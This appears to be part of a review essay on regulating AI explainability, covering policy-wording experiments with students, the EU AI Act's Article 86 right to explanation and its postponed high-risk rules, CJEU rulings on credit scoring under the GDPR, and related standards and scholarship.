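If vague wording is the main problem, better wording should produce better explanations. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, first examined whether people could write a better policy. For ten weeks, an undergraduate with a policy background drafted rules for explaining AI applications, and a computer science undergraduate tried to comply with them or get around them. Researchers from both fields advised both students.

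The early drafts were poor. One required developers to report the system's "confidence", which the engineers could interpret in several ways. Another limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, which the engineers found too short for enough information. The drafts improved once they required developers to identify an explanation's audience and purpose and to provide evidence that it worked, ideally from tests with real users. Nahar and colleagues are optimistic that clear and enforceable policy is possible, but the team judged its own drafts and did not produce a final policy.

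A team with some of the same members then tested whether developers would respond to such wording. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025, revised 2026), Nahar, Omar and colleagues ran two experiments with 194 graduate students. The students had to explain a hypothetical device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device grades the disease from 0 to 4 using an image of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Each student spent about eight hours preparing general information about the device and an explanation of an individual result.

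In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 124 students to six versions of a policy. The short versions contained a single sentence from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The long versions added a list of requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and writing at an eighth-grade reading level. Each version stated one of two purposes (preserving people's dignity or helping humans and AI work together) or none. The students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grade. In the second experiment, 70 students received the long policy, and the researchers graded them on whether they followed it.

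The policy's wording made little difference. Students mostly included what they already knew how to produce, such as accuracy figures, whether or not their version asked for it. They often claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, an early report on the first experiment, Tjaden (2025) found that students with the long policy engaged more with its specific requirements. But 58% of those with the short policy claimed that their explanations served the policy's purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one. These figures come from the students' self-assessments, so they are weak evidence about the explanations themselves.

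Grading raised compliance with almost every requirement, though some rates stayed low. Only 20% of students in the second experiment reported which personal data the system used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The quality of the explanations hardly changed:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 124 | 70 |
| Policy | Six versions | One long version |
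| Compliance | Self-assessed | Graded |
| Individual explanations that required machine-learning expertise | 87.7% | 85.7% |

Many students gave patients an image with highlighted areas but didn't explain what the highlights meant. One printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Only four explanations across both experiments reached the required reading level. Grading led more students to cover practical matters, such as what a patient should do next, but no other kind of failure became significantly less common. A few students clearly explained the diagnosis, what it meant and how urgently the patient should see a specialist, which showed that the task was possible, but most did not know how to approach it.

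These results seriously challenge the idea that more precise wording is enough, but they have limits. All the students took the same course, which had taught them mostly technical explanation methods. Most had some work, research or internship experience, but they had no access to nurses or patients, which a company's developers might have. The researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on patients. The second experiment took place in a different semester, and its instructions also specified the audience, so grading was not the only change. A poor grade is also a much milder threat than a fine or losing the right to sell a device.

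The long policy also gave details only about what an explanation should contain. Nahar and colleagues recommend that policymakers suggest techniques, such as interviewing users or testing explanations on them, and define adequate evidence of compliance. Nobody has yet shown in a comparable experiment that this works better, but it addresses the difficulty the students had.

Practitioners still want clearer rules. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and technology between December 2024 and March 2025. Several complained that the AI Act does not define what counts as transparent or interpretable, and some feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to comply. They wanted sector-specific rules and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under a regulator's supervision.

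The sample was small, since only eight of the 50 candidates expressed interest. The interviewers also asked directly whether any of the Act's requirements were unclear, which invites complaints about vagueness. However, three of the experts also said that companies often lack the technical skill to use explanation methods properly, a problem that clearer legal wording would not solve.

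## What happened to the laws, the standards and the paper after 2023

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a year after Nannini and colleagues published their review, which judged the law by the Council's draft of November 2022. Two changes since that draft affect their conclusions. Deployers must again be able to interpret a system's output, and some affected people now have a right to an explanation.

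### Explanation in the adopted AI Act

The wording of Article 13 returned almost to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", whereas the Council had wanted deployers only to understand and use the system. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. This should help a bank make sense of an applicant's score, but the provider still has no obligations to the applicant under this article. The Act does not define how much transparency is sufficient, so the review's complaint about provider discretion still applies.

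The right for affected people is in Article 86. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has this right under the following conditions:

- A deployer made a decision about her on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The annex covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The right does not extend to the systems in point 2 of the annex, which concerns critical infrastructure.
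- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Because the last condition depends on what she considers harmful, a bank could not easily refuse her request by disputing the harm.

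The right does not apply where EU or national law exempts a particular use of AI, or where other EU law already provides the right. The Act's Recital 171, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, may narrow the right further because it refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the system's output. If a loan officer looks at the score but refuses the loan mainly for other reasons, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the Act.

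This right is weaker than the one Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed in 2022, which would have covered every AI system under the Act and given people the explanation along with the decision. Because the law does include a right to explanation, the review's conclusion that the legislators had weakened explanation is true of the 2022 draft but out of date for the enacted law.

The paper's broader criticism holds up better. Article 86 does not require fidelity or a particular type of explanation, and it includes no test of whether the recipient understood the explanation. The Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply Article 13 and the other technical requirements, but it does not have to issue any on Article 86. The Act also sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaking Article 86, so the penalty depends on each country's law.

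### When the rules apply

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law took effect, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and most of the duties attached to them, including Article 13. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

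The legislators gave the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the change. Nannini and colleagues had warned in 2023 that many of the relevant standards were unfinished, and three years later this was delaying the law.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. The general starting date in *Article 113* is still 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not change it. Before the amendment, the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) had given the same date for Article 86. On the wording of the law, then, the right already applies.

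The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have little practical effect yet. It depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is among those postponed. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

The bank could also cite the amended Article 111. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private ones have no such deadline. A bank that bought its system in 2026 and never changed the design could perhaps avoid Article 86 indefinitely.

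The amended articles do not settle the matter. An applicant could reasonably argue that the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86, and that a right nobody can use makes little sense.

### Does the Act require explainable AI?

Panigutti and colleagues took a different view of the draft Act at the 2023 conference where Nannini and colleagues presented their review. In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, they argued that the Act relies on documentation and human oversight, and neither requires XAI methods nor bans black-box systems. They illustrated this with AI-based proctoring, in which software monitors students during an exam.

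The two papers mostly agree about what was in the draft but differ over whether the absence of an XAI requirement is a fault. Nannini and colleagues saw a gap that providers could exploit, while Panigutti and colleagues emphasised that XAI methods were still under intense research. Both papers identified much the same technical limitations, and legislators have good reason not to require methods with such faults.

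Article 86 qualifies this reading, because for opaque systems a duty to explain decisions may amount to a duty to use XAI. The article does not require an XAI method, and a bank that scores applicants with a short list of rules can state the rule that applied. But a bank that uses a large neural network has to find out what the main elements of a decision were, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some post-hoc method. Sovrano and colleagues, who score XAI methods against the Act's requirements, point to technical problems that still need research and clearer rules.

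### A refused phone contract

In December 2023, while legislators were finishing the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice took a first step towards settling the old dispute over the GDPR. In its SCHUFA judgment, about a German credit agency, the Court held that an automatically calculated credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. This closed part of a loophole, because a bank could no longer avoid the rules just by having an employee act on an agency's score.

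The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her financial standing insufficient. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency objected that this information was a trade secret.

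The company had told her little of use. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy, although the phone operator had refused her for not being creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and she sued again. An expert appointed by the new court recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produce the same value. The expert also recommended showing her other people's scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the calculation.

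An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h). It used Recital 71 to interpret the article but based the right on the article itself, which is binding. It accepted the main argument made by supporters of the right, that people need an explanation to contest a decision.

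The judgment is also more specific about the content of an explanation than anything in the GDPR:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
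- A national court may accept an account of how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" come close to requiring fidelity. A company whose post-hoc explanation did not match its model would have trouble meeting that requirement, though the judges did not discuss particular methods or say how accurate an approximation must be. CK was also entitled to be told why the result she had received differed from the one that lost her the contract.

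The last item in the list describes a counterfactual explanation. This suits companies, since counterfactuals are short and don't reveal the whole model, but the benefit to applicants is less clear. In Günther and colleagues' example, a bank letter gives a woman this kind of explanation by telling her to save another $10,000, advice that might no longer hold if she reapplied two years later. The judgment is about understanding and contesting a past decision, so a court might accept the letter without asking how long its advice would remain valid.

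The Court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a country may not have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Austrian law had such a rule. Nannini and colleagues left trade secrets outside their review, but in this case trade secrets had kept an affected person from getting an explanation for years.

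### How much Article 86 adds

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so every extension of that right under the GDPR narrows Article 86's scope. In *Right to explanation*, Radtke asks what remains of it after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. Before that judgment, *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, had argued that the new right would add little in practice. By contrast, *Déjà vu?*, a journal article comparing the GDPR and the AI Act, concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection.

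The GDPR right covers decisions made by machines alone, including scores that others rely on heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a human, such as a loan officer, makes the decision, as long as she bases it mainly on the system's output. It also entitles the applicant to learn what part the system played, which the GDPR does not expressly require.

| | Committee's Article 69c (2022) | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after the 2025 judgment |
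|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Law | Law |
| Systems | All AI systems under the Act | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Any automated processing of personal data |
| Human involvement | Allowed | Allowed | Decision must be solely automated, but this can include a score on which others draw strongly |
| Subject of the explanation | System's role, main parameters, input data | System's role, main elements of the decision | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |

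"Draws strongly" and "based mainly upon" are close in meaning, so Article 86 may add little in credit scoring. It could add more in recruitment or public benefits, where officials more often weigh a system's output against other evidence. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a 2025 study of decisions by courts and data protection authorities across the EU, concludes that the AI Act's right leaves many legal questions unanswered and suggests using the GDPR cases to interpret that right.

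The GDPR may change too. The Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The other laws and standards

The AI Liability Directive never became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. People who sue over damage from an AI system therefore did not gain the special right to evidence that Nannini and colleagues had described.

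In the US, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights lost its political support when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Sponsors reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2023 and 2025 after earlier versions had failed. The old credit rule, which the review left out, remained the clearest US requirement to explain a decision to the person affected.

British law has moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform people about such decisions and let them object and ask for a human to intervene. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not bind British courts, so the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" could come to require less disclosure in Britain than in the EU. The government strengthened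 the algorithmic transparency standard in 2024 by making it mandatory for central government departments.

Two of the previously unfinished international standards came out in 2025. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to explainability for different stakeholders, and ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information needed to make an AI system transparent. They fill part of the gap in vocabulary that the review identified. Both are voluntary, and following them does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. To get that presumption, a provider needs to follow a harmonised European standard. In 2026, the legislators cited the delay in getting these standards from CEN and CENELEC.

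### How others have used the review

In April 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications that also counts citations, listed 46 works citing the review. They include Nahar and colleagues' experiments on policy wording and Günther and colleagues' proposal for explanation cards. These two are the most useful because both teams turned a complaint from the review into something they could test or build.

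Other citations are brief. For instance, *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, a 2024 conference paper by Nannini, cites the review in its opening paragraph for the point that policy documents may not reflect an informed view of explainability. This is also a self-citation, so the total of 46 citations somewhat overstates other researchers' interest.

The review appears to have drawn no sustained critique. Panigutti and colleagues come closest to disagreeing with it, but they published at the same time and were not responding to it. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the findings are right, since researchers seldom rebut surveys of policy documents. Readers who cite the paper only for its general conclusion could easily miss errors such as attributing the Council's draft to the Commission.

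The review probably did not bring about Article 86 either, because the legal affairs committee's proposal predates the review. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for the right to explanation. It now wants explanations that let consumers effectively challenge a decision.

### Nannini's later work

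Nannini's 2024 paper is partly a sequel to the review, and its method is more transparent. He searched the database Scopus in April 2024 for peer-reviewed work from 2016 onwards on the EU's right to explanation, and followed citations to find more. He reports what he excluded and what he recorded from each paper, such as its discipline, main arguments and proposed solutions.

He then compared the problems he found in this literature with the final AI Act and produced a framework that maps what providers, deployers, oversight bodies and affected people each want from an explanation and what they might lose by it. A company may want to protect its trade secrets, for example, while an applicant wants enough detail to contest a refusal. Another obstacle is that EU countries have implemented the GDPR's rules on automated decisions differently, and some regulators may lack the expertise to examine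 complex systems.

Nannini also discusses ways to avoid the cost of explaining every decision individually. One is a layered approach, which he had supported in another 2024 article with several co-authors. Everyone would get a general explanation of the system, and only people facing riskier decisions would get one tailored to their case. Other scholars would rely more on audits and impact assessments, so that individuals would not have to monitor algorithms themselves. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment limits the layered approach, because anyone significantly affected by an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of their own result.

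His introduction is less careful about which duties fall on whom. He writes that the Act requires providers to ensure explanations of individual outputs, but Article 86 requires the deployer to explain a decision. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer the means to interpret the output. A bank that buys an opaque system may therefore have to give an explanation that only the vendor knows how to produce.

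Nannini has since taken a leading role in writing parts of the European standard on AI trustworthiness, which is meant to support the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. He now helps decide what the vague wording he criticised means for providers. As a harmonised standard, it could settle how transparent a system has to be under Article 13, and a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply. That presumption would not cover a bank answering a refused applicant under Article 86, because the Act limits it to the technical requirements on the systems themselves.
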